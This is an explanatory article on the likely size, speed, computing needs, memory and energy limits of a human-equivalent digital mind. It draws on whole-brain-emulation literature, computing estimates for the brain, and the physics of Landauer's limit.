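# How small and how fast a human-equivalent digital mind could be

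## What a small, fast digital mind would be

A digital mind is a computer program that perceives, remembers, learns, reasons and acts. Since the 1980s, some engineers and philosophers have argued that a digital mind equal to a human one could run on hardware smaller than a skull and think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than a person. Most of them meant a whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing the internal processes that cause it. Nobody has built one of a human brain, and the existing models of worms, fish and flies are partial. The case for small size and high speed therefore rests on estimates of what a brain computes, physics, measurements on chips, and unbuilt designs.

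The human brain shows that human thought can run at ordinary speed on a little over a litre of matter and the power of a dim light bulb. It is still an open question whether some other material could do the same work in less space or less time.

### Emulation and simulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes simulation from emulation in a way the field still uses. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce them, at some suitable level of description.

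They also give a stricter version. Let a system have a state x that changes from moment to moment by a rule f, under inputs I, and let a rule g turn the state into outputs:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and stays within a small tolerance of the original. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Read strictly, the tolerance requirement excludes brains, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, and the smallest initial difference makes a chaotic system and its copy drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a less strict test, in which the model's error need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

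*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model learns the statistics of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but the diary holds too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If someone asks the model about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none.

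Even a far richer record, covering a whole lifetime's experiences and actions, would fall short. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that such a recording would take under 2 × 10¹⁴ bits and that the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths (a synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another). Most of the brain's information, however, is in its wiring. Identifying which of 86 billion neurons a synapse leads to takes about 36 bits, so 10¹⁴ synapses require nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly twenty times the size of the recording.

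The size and speed of an emulation depend on which "suitable level of description" is chosen, because each added layer of detail steeply increases the computation required. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that there is a scale, somewhere between the atom and the whole brain, below which the details don't matter, much as one can predict what a computer will calculate without following its electrons. They accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such scale exists. When they polled the experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most answers fell between a network of simple spiking neurons and a model that also tracks ion channels and the concentrations of chemicals in each part of each cell. Two participants thought that still finer detail might be necessary, at least at first.

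Zanichelli and colleagues add two thresholds. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the living brain's neurons, and they use "minimal brain emulation" for the least a model must contain to count as an emulation, based on features such as its wiring, cell types and plasticity (the changes in synapses that learning depends on). A model can meet this minimum without being accurate, because how well its predictions match a real brain is measured separately. In ordinary usage, "simulation" also covers any run of a brain model, whether or not the model counts as an emulation.

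"Human-equivalent" here means equal in function: able to do and learn what a person can. Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible achievements, from an inventory of parts, to a model with the full human range of behaviour and learning, to one that matches a particular person, to one that could hold down a human job. A system that is human-equivalent in this sense may or may not be conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom treat consciousness as a separate matter, because it requires the assumption that different physical materials can produce the same mental state, and they leave it unexamined, as do Zanichelli and colleagues.

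A digital mind could also be human-equivalent without being an emulation. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* compares today's language models to aeroplanes, which fly without the feathers and muscles of birds. An emulation has a known target, the brain, but for other designs the brain's numbers are only a rough guide, and such a machine might need much more or much less hardware than an emulation.

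### The brain's basic figures

| Quantity | Approximate value in an adult human |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Volume | 1.2 to 1.4 litres |
| Power | 20 watts |
| Duration of a spike | 1 millisecond |
| Signal speed along nerve fibres | 0.5 to 120 metres per second |

A spike is the brief electrical pulse a neuron uses to signal other neurons. The synapse count is the least certain entry. Schons implies about 3,000 to 6,000 synapses per neuron, which would give 2.6 to 5.2 × 10¹⁴ in total, near the middle of the range.

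The brain's parts are slow compared with electronics. A signal takes a little over a millisecond to travel 15 centimetres, about the width of a brain, on the fastest fibres and 300 milliseconds on the slowest. The brain compensates by having billions of cells work at once, but its slow parts are the reason people expect a machine to be faster.

### The speed-up factor

An emulation can run at a different speed from its original and still count as an emulation. The speed-up factor is the number of seconds of brain time that pass per second of clock time, so a factor of 1 is real time. At a factor of 1,000, a subjective year passes in under nine hours. At one million, it passes in about 32 seconds, and a forty-year career passes in 21 minutes. The factor measures only speed, so a fast emulation of a mediocre chess player has more time to think about each move but no more skill.

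A speed-up factor below 1 means the model runs slower than a biological brain. Researchers often publish such results as the inverse, a slowdown factor. Sandberg and Bostrom list a 2005 simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich of 10¹¹ simple neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on a cluster of 27 processors. One second of brain time took 4.2 million seconds, or nearly seven weeks, to simulate, a speed-up factor of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

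### Where the idea comes from

*Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler's popular book about machines that would build things molecule by molecule, contains an early estimate that the factor could reach a million. Drexler noted that synapses respond in thousandths of a second, while the experimental electronic switches of the day responded a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at under 100 metres per second, and electronic signals travel a million times faster. He used the smaller ratio because signal speed would limit the overall speed. He then argued that a brainlike structure made of molecular parts would fit in less than a cubic centimetre, and that the shorter paths would raise the factor above ten million. The arithmetic is correct, because shrinking a 1.3-litre brain to one cubic centimetre shortens every distance about elevenfold.

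Heat made Drexler more cautious. His "conservative design" would run at a million times the brain's speed in a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, drawing 15 megawatts, with three tons of water a minute flowing through its cooling channels. Every ten seconds it would do as much design work as an engineer does in a year of eight-hour days. Drexler got the power figure by multiplying the brain's heat output by a million, which assumes that the machine would use about as much energy on each step of thought as neurons do. He recognized that a synapse is more than a switch, so he gave every synapse-equivalent its own tiny mechanical computer to handle learning.

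The roboticist Hans Moravec came to the subject through computing power. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he complained that his field's machines were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks humans are specially wired for. His *Book Review* of Drexler appeared in *Technology Review* in 1986. *Mind Children* (1988) described software replacing a conscious brain neuron by neuron, which Sandberg and Bostrom count as the first popular account of a technical route to emulation. They find earlier traces of the idea in J. D. Bernal's speculations of 1929 and Arthur C. Clarke's fiction of 1956, and they credit Ralph Merkle with the first careful analysis, a 1989 report on mapping the brain's wiring. The economist Robin Hanson, who later called emulated people "ems", began working out the economics of emulation in 1994.

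Sandberg and Bostrom's report turned this literature into a research programme, listing what scanning, image processing and computing would have to achieve. It offers only limited support for Drexler's mug, since it is mainly about when and how the first emulation could arrive. The first emulations may well have to model more detail than later ones, because researchers will not yet know what can safely be left out. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that emulating a human brain would take roughly an entire data centre and is probably a few decades away. This does not conflict with Drexler's cubic centimetre, because the institute's estimate assumes foreseeable hardware and his depends on what he thought molecular engineering would eventually allow.

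### Four budgets

How small and fast a digital mind can be depends on four physical limits: operations, memory, communication and heat. A machine can be well within one of these limits and still exceed another.

Operations are steps of arithmetic, and a machine's speed is usually measured by how many it performs each second, in FLOP/s. Izhikevich's cluster handled 10¹⁵ synapses by regenerating the connections whenever it needed them. This saved memory but meant that 27 processors took weeks to simulate one second of brain activity.

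Memory has to hold the state of every neuron and synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which one current graphics processor (GPU) can supply. They estimate that it also needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, but the largest GPU they cite has only 0.288 terabytes.

Communication is limited both by how much data a machine can move and by how long each signal takes to arrive. Schons expects the 20,000 GPUs of a human-scale run to spend most of their time moving data. Adding chips would not fix the delay, because at a speed-up of one million, a millisecond of brain time lasts a nanosecond, in which light travels 30 centimetres.

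The other three all produce heat, which has to leave through a surface or in a coolant. Packing the circuits tightly shortens the wires, which helps communication, but leaves less room for cooling. This is why Drexler's design, with only a cubic centimetre of circuitry, is the size of a mug and needs a water main to cool it.

Running the mind faster raises some hardware requirements more than others. A thousandfold speed-up requires a thousand times as many operations per second, and signals must arrive in a thousandth of the time. It also requires a thousand times as much cooling, unless each operation uses less energy. The amount of memory stays the same, but the machine must read and write it a thousand times faster.

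### Four claims about possibility

People who call a small, fast mind "possible" may mean any of four things, and the evidence for one often does duty for another.

The weakest claim is that no physical law forbids such a mind. The evidence comes from computability theory and from physical limits such as the speed of light, the minimum heat that computing must produce, and the rate at which a surface can shed that heat. If brain activity is physically computable, a general-purpose computer can in principle compute it, but Sandberg and Bostrom add that this does not show that the computation is feasible.

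A stronger claim is that a consistent design exists on paper, meaning that someone has specified the parts and calculated that they would work together within all four budgets at once. Scaling arguments, which calculate how size, speed and heat change together, can show that a design fails. Sandberg and Bostrom borrow a further test from the writer Nick Szabo, who asks for a "falsifiable design", in which the designer lists the assumptions that no laboratory has tested and proposes experiments to test them. Drexler's mug falls between this claim and the weaker one. He gave its power and coolant flow, but it relied on molecular assemblers that nobody had built.

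Another claim is that a component works, and the evidence for it is a measurement. The fast switches Drexler cited existed in 1986, and chips that imitate small groups of neurons exist now. But a switch tested on a laboratory bench doesn't have to exchange signals with a hundred trillion others or operate packed among them while they all give off heat.

Only a timed run of a complete model can support the last claim, that a whole system runs. The closest attempt so far that Schons describes is a 2024 run in which researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs. It took about ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain time, which is 1/120 of life speed. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, which Schons estimates is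 five to ten times too few. The model has enough neurons to pass the 90% threshold of Zanichelli and colleagues, but its wiring is guessed, so it is still a simulation in the narrow sense, and no human emulation has yet run at any speed.

Scenario studies and forecasts establish none of the four. They usually assume one and explore what would follow, or when. All four depend on estimates of the brain's computation, because nobody can judge whether a machine is big enough without knowing roughly how much computation it must do.

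## Estimates of how much a brain computes and stores

Published estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second. Most of this range comes from disagreement over how much biological detail a working copy needs. Uncertainty about anatomy adds little, since the number of synapses is uncertain only by a factor of about ten.

### What each level of detail costs

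The common model of a spiking neuron that needs the least computation is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Inputs raise the cell's voltage, which drains away between inputs. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of brain time. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron also tracks the channels that let sodium and potassium through the cell membrane. It reproduces the shape of real spikes and takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. A multi-compartment neuron repeats the calculation for each electrically separate part of the cell, so five compartments take about five times as many operations as one.

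A more detailed model can reproduce behaviour that a point neuron can't. Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs, can produce local spikes, but a point neuron has no dendrites. If thinking depends on those spikes, a network of point neurons won't reproduce it at any speed. The most detailed method, molecular dynamics, simulates individual atoms. Even the fastest machines can simulate only a few microseconds this way, while ion channels often take milliseconds or longer to open and close. Zanichelli and colleagues think using it to simulate even one neuron is unrealistic at present.

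Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a whole human brain in real time at several levels of detail. For each level, they multiplied the number of things the model tracks by the operations each one needs per time step and by the number of time steps per second. Each level in the table adds detail to the ones above it.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (bytes) |
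|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 4. Spiking network | Single neurons, their spikes and synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each compartment | 10²² | 10¹⁶ |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| 7. Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁹ |
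| 8. Protein complexes | The states of assembled proteins | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell those assemblies are | 10³⁰ | 10²¹ |
| 10. Single molecules | Position and velocity of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10²⁶ |

Sandberg and Bostrom describe these estimates as order-of-magnitude and open to debate. For spiking networks, they assume 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations per connection and a thousand steps per second. These multiply to 10¹⁹ operations per second, but the printed figure is mistakenly a tenth of that.

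Nobody knows which level of detail is necessary, so a forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute samples it at random from a distribution centred on detailed electrophysiology, with a variance of one level. Moving one level down, to the metabolome, multiplies the operations by a thousand, while moving one level up, to spiking networks, divides them by at least a thousand. The move up only reduces memory from 10 petabytes to 8 (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes), so memory is better constrained than operations as long as a spiking or electrophysiological model is enough.

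### How much would be enough

The estimates in the table are for copying a brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) asked instead how much computing power a machine would need to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating this.

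The mechanistic method counts the brain's parts and multiplies by the operations needed to model each one well enough. It is the oldest and most common approach, but its inputs are often guesses. In Sandberg and Bostrom's list of earlier estimates, the inventor Ray Kurzweil assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Bostrom's own 1998 estimate assumes 5,000 synapses per neuron and 100 signals per second, each worth five bits, and comes to about 10¹⁷. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas assumed only 10 signals per second, a change that alone would reduce Bostrom's figure by a factor of ten. Carlsmith finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thinks the arguments for going lower are stronger than those for going higher, though he notes that it is generally easier to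 show that a given amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary.

The functional method involves measuring what a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scaling up to the whole brain. Moravec used this method with the retina. According to Sandberg and Bostrom's summary, he took the number of instructions a vision program needs for similar elementary processing, repeated ten times a second, and scaled up to get 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Merkle's version of the calculation gave 10¹² to 10¹⁴. Instructions per second are not quite the same unit as FLOP/s, and the ratio between them varied at least a hundredfold across the real computers Sandberg and Bostrom compared.

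Moravec's method is appealing because it needs no theory of what synapses do, but it assumes that the program does everything the retina does and that the rest of the brain is like the retina. Carlsmith doubts both assumptions and gives functional estimates less weight than mechanistic ones. Some later estimates, based on artificial neural networks trained to reproduce the responses of retinal neurons, are higher. Comparisons with the visual cortex avoid some of the retina's peculiarities, but it is less clear what the visual cortex computes. Carlsmith takes these comparisons as weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ isn't much too low.

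His third method derives an upper limit from the brain's energy use. Erasing one bit at body temperature must release about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat (the Landauer limit), so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. The largest estimates in the literature are hard to reconcile with this limit. The physicist Jack Tuszynski reached 10²⁸ operations per second by treating the protein units of microtubules, the struts inside cells, as bits that switch every nanosecond. If every operation erased a bit, the brain would give off at least 30 megawatts of heat.

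The ceiling applies to the computing that a brain does. Simulating the brain's chemistry can take far more operations, just as simulating a waterfall takes many although the water computes nothing. The lower rows of Sandberg and Bostrom's table may therefore be correct estimates for models much more detailed than a mind needs. Carlsmith doesn't regard the energy argument as conclusive, but thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the ceiling.

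Finally, the communication method uses how much data the brain's parts can exchange as evidence of how much they can compute. Freitas's assumptions, which include 10 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, give 10¹⁴ bits per second. Carlsmith discusses this method only briefly and did not vet its numbers.

Carlsmith's personal judgement is that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹ at under 10%. His training is in philosophy, and he warns that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. He also assumes that the machine has as much memory and communication as the arithmetic requires. So 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is a reasonable central guess at one of the four budgets, but it is uncertain by at least two orders of magnitude in either direction, and no one has tested it on a machine.

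### Two scenarios from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues start from particular models and add up the computation they require. Their "simplified lower-bound" scenario, meant to capture only minimal spiking behaviour, combines leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with synapses at which each arriving spike produces a current that rises and decays along a fixed curve. At the per-neuron estimates above, simulating 86 billion such neurons takes 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, not counting the synapses.

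The more detailed scenario gives every neuron five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, which is probably enough to capture some of the computing that dendrites do. Its synapses follow the Tsodyks-Markram model, in which each synapse has a pool of resources that spikes use up and that refills over time. After several spikes in quick succession, the next one therefore has less effect on the receiving neuron.

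*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the total for the detailed scenario as 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in real time, 98% of it for synapses. With the post's count of 170 trillion synapses, the sum is:

8 × 10⁴ FLOP/s per synapse × 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Models of this type usually update everything every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second. That leaves about eight operations per synapse per update, which is modest for a synapse with a current and a resource pool to track. The remaining 2%, about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, goes to the neurons. With 86 billion neurons of five compartments each, that is roughly 650 operations per compartment per millisecond, well within the usual range for a Hodgkin-Huxley model. The figures are therefore consistent with each other, which was worth checking because an AI model helped write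 the post.

The total for the same model ranges from 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with 10¹⁴ synapses to 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with 10¹⁵. More compartments would also raise the total, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that highly detailed models could need hundreds per neuron. With 500 per neuron, the neurons would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, more than the synapses. Event-driven simulation would remove much of the synaptic computation. Both scenarios leave out glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond, so the detailed scenario is not an upper bound.

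All these figures are for running a finished model. Fitting the model to a brain takes additional computation, which Zanichelli and colleagues decline to estimate because it varies too much. In machine learning, training a model can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that took about 10¹⁹ operations to train and uses about 10¹⁰ to label a picture.

### Memory

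The memory an emulation needs is roughly the number of synapses, including idle ones, multiplied by the bytes stored for each. Both numbers are uncertain.

| Bytes per synapse | 10¹⁴ synapses | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses | 10¹⁵ synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 petabytes | 0.17 petabytes | 1 petabyte |
| 4 | 0.4 petabytes | 0.7 petabytes | 4 petabytes |
| 8 | 0.8 petabytes | 1.4 petabytes | 8 petabytes |
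| 12.5 | 1.3 petabytes | 2.1 petabytes | 12.5 petabytes |
| 30 | 3 petabytes | 5 petabytes | 30 petabytes |

Zanichelli and colleagues assume that each changing quantity is stored as a 32-bit number, which takes four bytes. Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network uses eight bytes per synapse, four for where the connection leads and four for its state, so its 10¹⁵ synapses take 8 petabytes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* allows about 100 bits, or 12.5 bytes, for a synapse's connection, strength, type and position on the dendrite, which gives roughly 2 petabytes in total. For a running emulation that also learns, its estimate rises to 3 to 5 petabytes, or 18 to 29 bytes per synapse.

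Sandberg and Bostrom's list of estimates ends with a much larger figure, 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits for a Hodgkin-Huxley brain, which Zanichelli and colleagues repeat as the top of the roadmap's range for storage. The exponent appears to be a misprint. The inputs are 10¹¹ neurons, 10⁴ compartments per neuron and 14 bytes per compartment, which multiply to 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, or 14 petabytes, close to the other electrophysiological estimates.

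A mind might need much less storage. Theoretical models of memory networks store slightly under one bit per synapse, and arguments from the geometry of the wiring suggest 3 to 5 bits. At one bit each, 170 trillion synapses hold about 21 terabytes, a hundredth of the 2 petabytes above. From memory experiments, the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the Landauer of the energy limit) estimated that people take in about two bits per second while awake, which adds up to 1.5 × 10⁹ bits over a lifetime, or less than 200 megabytes.

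Landauer's figure measures what people can show that they have learned. It leaves out the machinery for perceiving, moving and reasoning, much of which a newborn brain already has in some form, and it doesn't measure how compactly that machinery could be encoded. An emulation can't save storage by keeping only the learned information, because it copies the wiring without identifying which parts hold that information. A digital mind of another design might be able to, though nobody has shown how small such a design could be.

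### A mind that cannot learn

Both 2025 scenarios omit long-term plasticity, which lasts for hours or days, and Zanichelli and colleagues say the resulting emulations could not form new memories. The resource pools in the detailed scenario change with use but recover within seconds.

The omission matters more for a mind than for a laboratory model. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that an emulation with frozen synapses might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Such a system would not be human-equivalent, and running it faster would make the problem more pressing. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, five minutes of subjective time pass in 0.3 seconds, after which the extra speed would be of no use.

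Adding plasticity could increase the required computation and storage slightly or enormously. In one common rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker when the order is reversed. Modeling this takes a few more stored numbers and operations per synapse. But the simple form of the rule fails to reproduce how real synapses respond to bursts and to different firing rates, and more accurate rules must track combinations of several spikes, or the calcium flowing into the cell.

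Real learning also depends on enzymes, gene expression and protein synthesis. The post argues that these details matter because benzodiazepines impair memory formation and lack of sleep disrupts consolidation, while patients who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The comparison is suggestive, but a drug shifts many synapses in the same direction at once, and small, scattered errors in a model might do less harm. Direct measurement would settle the question, but nobody can do it yet, because the methods that resolve single synapses across a volume of brain destroy the tissue and so can't follow the same synapses from one day to the next.

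If learning does require explicit protein chemistry, the relevant estimate in Sandberg and Bostrom's table is 10²⁶ FLOP/s, for simulating the proteome. That figure is for updating every protein concentration 10,000 times a second, although many of the changes involved in learning take minutes or hours. A model that updated the slow chemistry once a second would need about 10²² FLOP/s, still a thousand times more than the detailed scenario of 2025.

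### What a factor of ten thousand does

The detailed scenario requires roughly 10,000 times as much computation as Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Spread evenly over 170 trillion synapses, Carlsmith's figure allows about six operations per synapse per second. The detailed scenario uses about eight operations per synapse for each update, but it makes 10,000 updates per second. The estimates therefore differ mainly in how often each synapse is updated, and much less in how complicated a synapse is. Even if synapses required no computation, the detailed scenario would still need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the neurons, which is 300 times Carlsmith's central figure.

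The two numbers are compatible because they estimate different things. The higher one is a sound estimate of what a specific model requires, though nobody has shown that model to be sufficient or necessary. The lower one is a judgement about what some program could achieve, and nobody has written that program. Figures near the top of the range are easier to defend for a copy of a particular brain, while a mind of a different design might need 10¹⁵ or less.

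This uncertainty carries over to every later figure for power, volume or speed. At 10⁻¹² joules per operation, a mind that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would draw one kilowatt, about as much as an electric heater, and one that needs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would draw ten megawatts. If the smaller machine fits in a litre, the larger one, built at the same density, would take up ten cubic metres. A computer just fast enough to run the more demanding mind in real time could run the less demanding one 10,000 times faster than real time, if its memory and wiring could keep up.

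## What physics limits: operations, memory and energy

Three physical limits apply to every computer, whatever it is made of. Erasing information produces heat, a given amount of energy allows only so many changes of state per second, and a given volume holds only so much information. Only the heat limit is close to what a digital mind would require.

### The heat of erasing a bit

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer asked whether computing must produce heat. He pictured a bit as a particle in one of two valleys separated by a ridge, where the left valley stands for 0 and the right for 1. Anyone who knows that the particle is on the left can push it over the ridge, brake it on the way down and recover all the energy. But a computer applies the same procedure to a bit whatever its value. Without friction, no single pattern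 of pushes can bring the particle to rest on the right from both starting points. The laws of motion also work in reverse, so the same reversed motion would have to end in two different places, which is impossible.

The minimum heat follows from counting states. A bit that may be 0 or 1 has twice as many physical states open to it as a bit that must be 1. Entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of states and k is Boltzmann's constant, so resetting the bit lowers its entropy by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall. The surroundings must therefore gain at least as much entropy as the bit loses, which at temperature T means heat of at least

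Q = kT ln 2 ≈ 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K.

This assumes that 0 and 1 are equally likely. If every bit is already 1, the reset changes nothing and need not produce heat. Landauer also warned that he had not shown that any device can reach the minimum. Cooling the computer lowers kT, but a refrigerator has to pump the heat out to warmer surroundings, and even an ideal one uses as much energy as the cooling saves.

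The minimum energy an operation needs depends only on how much information it loses. A NOT gate has no minimum, because its input can be worked out from its output. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, loses about 1.2 bits when its inputs are random and it doesn't keep them. Landauer put the minimum for a small machine built around an AND gate at 1.18 kT. His formula gives 0.82 kT, and he appears to have calculated the loss in bits and forgotten to multiply by ln 2.

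Some philosophers dispute Landauer's principle. John Earman and John Norton object that it depends on the second law, so it cannot be used to defend that law against Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that seems to lower entropy without doing work by sorting molecules. Charles Bennett defended the principle but said this objection had the greatest merit (Bennett 2003). The objection matters little here, because a digital mind that had to break the second law would be ruled out anyway. Other critics deny that heat is connected to a logical property such as reversibility, and an essay in *Inference* (2019) describes Landauer's link between the two as speculation.

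Experiments have answered part of this criticism. In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012), Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues used a laser to create the two valleys. The laser jumped between two points 10,000 times a second, which gave a silica bead in water two places to rest. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser to lower the barrier, dragged the bead to one side by moving its container, and then restored the barrier. The mean heat released, typically averaged over more than 600 cycles, approached kT ln 2 when a cycle lasted tens of seconds and rose as they shortened the cycle.

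This was not a tight test, because the bead ended up on the correct side only about 95% of the time at best, and unreliable erasure has a lower minimum energy. At 90% reliability the minimum is 0.37 kT, about half of kT ln 2. Later experiments were more precise. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, tracked a fluorescent particle with a camera and used electrodes to push it as if the valleys were there. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a cantilever, a microscopic springboard whose position stores the bit. The same laboratory had already come within 1% of the Landauer limit in slow erasures. Other groups have come close to the limit with nanomagnets, electrical circuits and quantum systems.

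### Erasing quickly

All these devices approach the limit only when they erase slowly, and a useful computer can't wait. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Optimal finite-time bit erasure under full control*, calculated the least work for an erasure of fixed duration, assuming that the experimenter can reshape the whole landscape at will. For a particle with strong friction that ends in equilibrium, the average work over a duration τ is

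W = kT (ln 2 + B/τ).

The constant B is roughly the time the particle would take to diffuse from one valley to the other, so how slow an erasure must be to get near the limit depends on the device. Diffusion over a tenth of the distance takes a hundredth of the time, so smaller bits can be erased faster for the same extra heat. The bead in water needed tens of seconds to get near the limit, while the cantilever, which vibrates 1,090 times a second, needed about a fifth of a second. By the same reasoning, a bit the size of a molecule could be erased far faster, though none of these experiments tested one.

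Barros and colleagues studied very fast erasure of a low-friction bit. They trained a neural network on a simulation of the cantilever to find efficient erasures, then ran those erasures on the real device. When an erasure lasted longer than about two milliseconds, the time the cantilever takes to settle, the work followed the formula above. In shorter erasures, the heat had no time to escape. Squeezing the cantilever's possible positions into half the space then doubles its temperature, which raises the minimum work from 0.69 kT to 1 kT. The work still increased with speed, but much more slowly than the formula predicts.

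The fast erasures failed in 0.1% to 1% of attempts. That is good for a cantilever, but even at 0.1%, a machine that made 10²⁰ erasures a second would get 10¹⁷ bits wrong every second. Correcting them would take more operations and produce more heat.

Other researchers work with electronic bits. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes an experiment in which the bit is the presence or absence of an electron in a quantum dot, a tiny trap on a nanowire. Raising the dot's energy at a varying rate instead of a constant one reduced the heat from erasing the bit. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) applies the theory to the type of memory cell that processors use for their fastest storage. Better schedules reduce the excess heat, but any erasure in a finite time gives off more than kT ln 2 (*Improving the efficiency of finite-time memory erasure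 with potential barrier shaping*, 2025).

### What 20 watts would pay for

At the Landauer limit, the brain's 20 watts would be enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, which is the ceiling in Carlsmith's energy argument. To compare this with the estimates of 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, we have to assume how many bits each operation erases. An operation that combines two 32-bit numbers and keeps only a 32-bit result erases about 32 bits. An ordinary circuit also erases bits at its internal gates, so for a circuit with thousands of gates, 10,000 bits per operation is a reasonable round figure.

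| Operations per second | Bits erased per operation | Bits erased per second | Least heat at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 32 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 0.09 milliwatts |
| 10¹⁵ | 10,000 | 10¹⁹ | 29 milliwatts |
| 10¹⁹ | 32 | 3 × 10²⁰ | 0.9 watts |
| 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 10²³ | 290 watts |

The limit leaves a great deal of room for a mind that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but much less for the detailed emulation of 2025. On ordinary logic, that emulation would use more than 14 times the brain's power even if every gate worked at the theoretical minimum energy. A better circuit or an event-driven method could lower that figure, so the emulation wouldn't necessarily need more power than a brain. Even so, the limit could matter for a small machine, especially a fast one.

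The table leaves out the energy that a real machine spends on moving data, correcting errors and erasing bits quickly. The figure used earlier to compare machines, 10⁻¹² joules per operation, is about 35,000 times the minimum energy for 10,000 erasures.

### How fast a system can change

A different limit governs speed. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a quantum system with average energy E takes at least

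t = h/4E

to reach a state that a measurement could tell apart from its first state with certainty. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A system can alternate between two states at this rate, but over a long sequence of different states the maximum is half as fast, 2E/h. Each joule therefore allows at most about 3 × 10³³ changes per second.

The proof assumes an isolated system and measures energy from the system's lowest possible level. Unlike the energy in Landauer's limit, this energy need not become heat. The machine has to contain it but can keep using it.

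Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, usually given as mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for one kilogram. He derived it from the energy needed to communicate a bit, and critics said he had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Margolus and Levitin avoid the problem by counting changes of state instead of bits sent.

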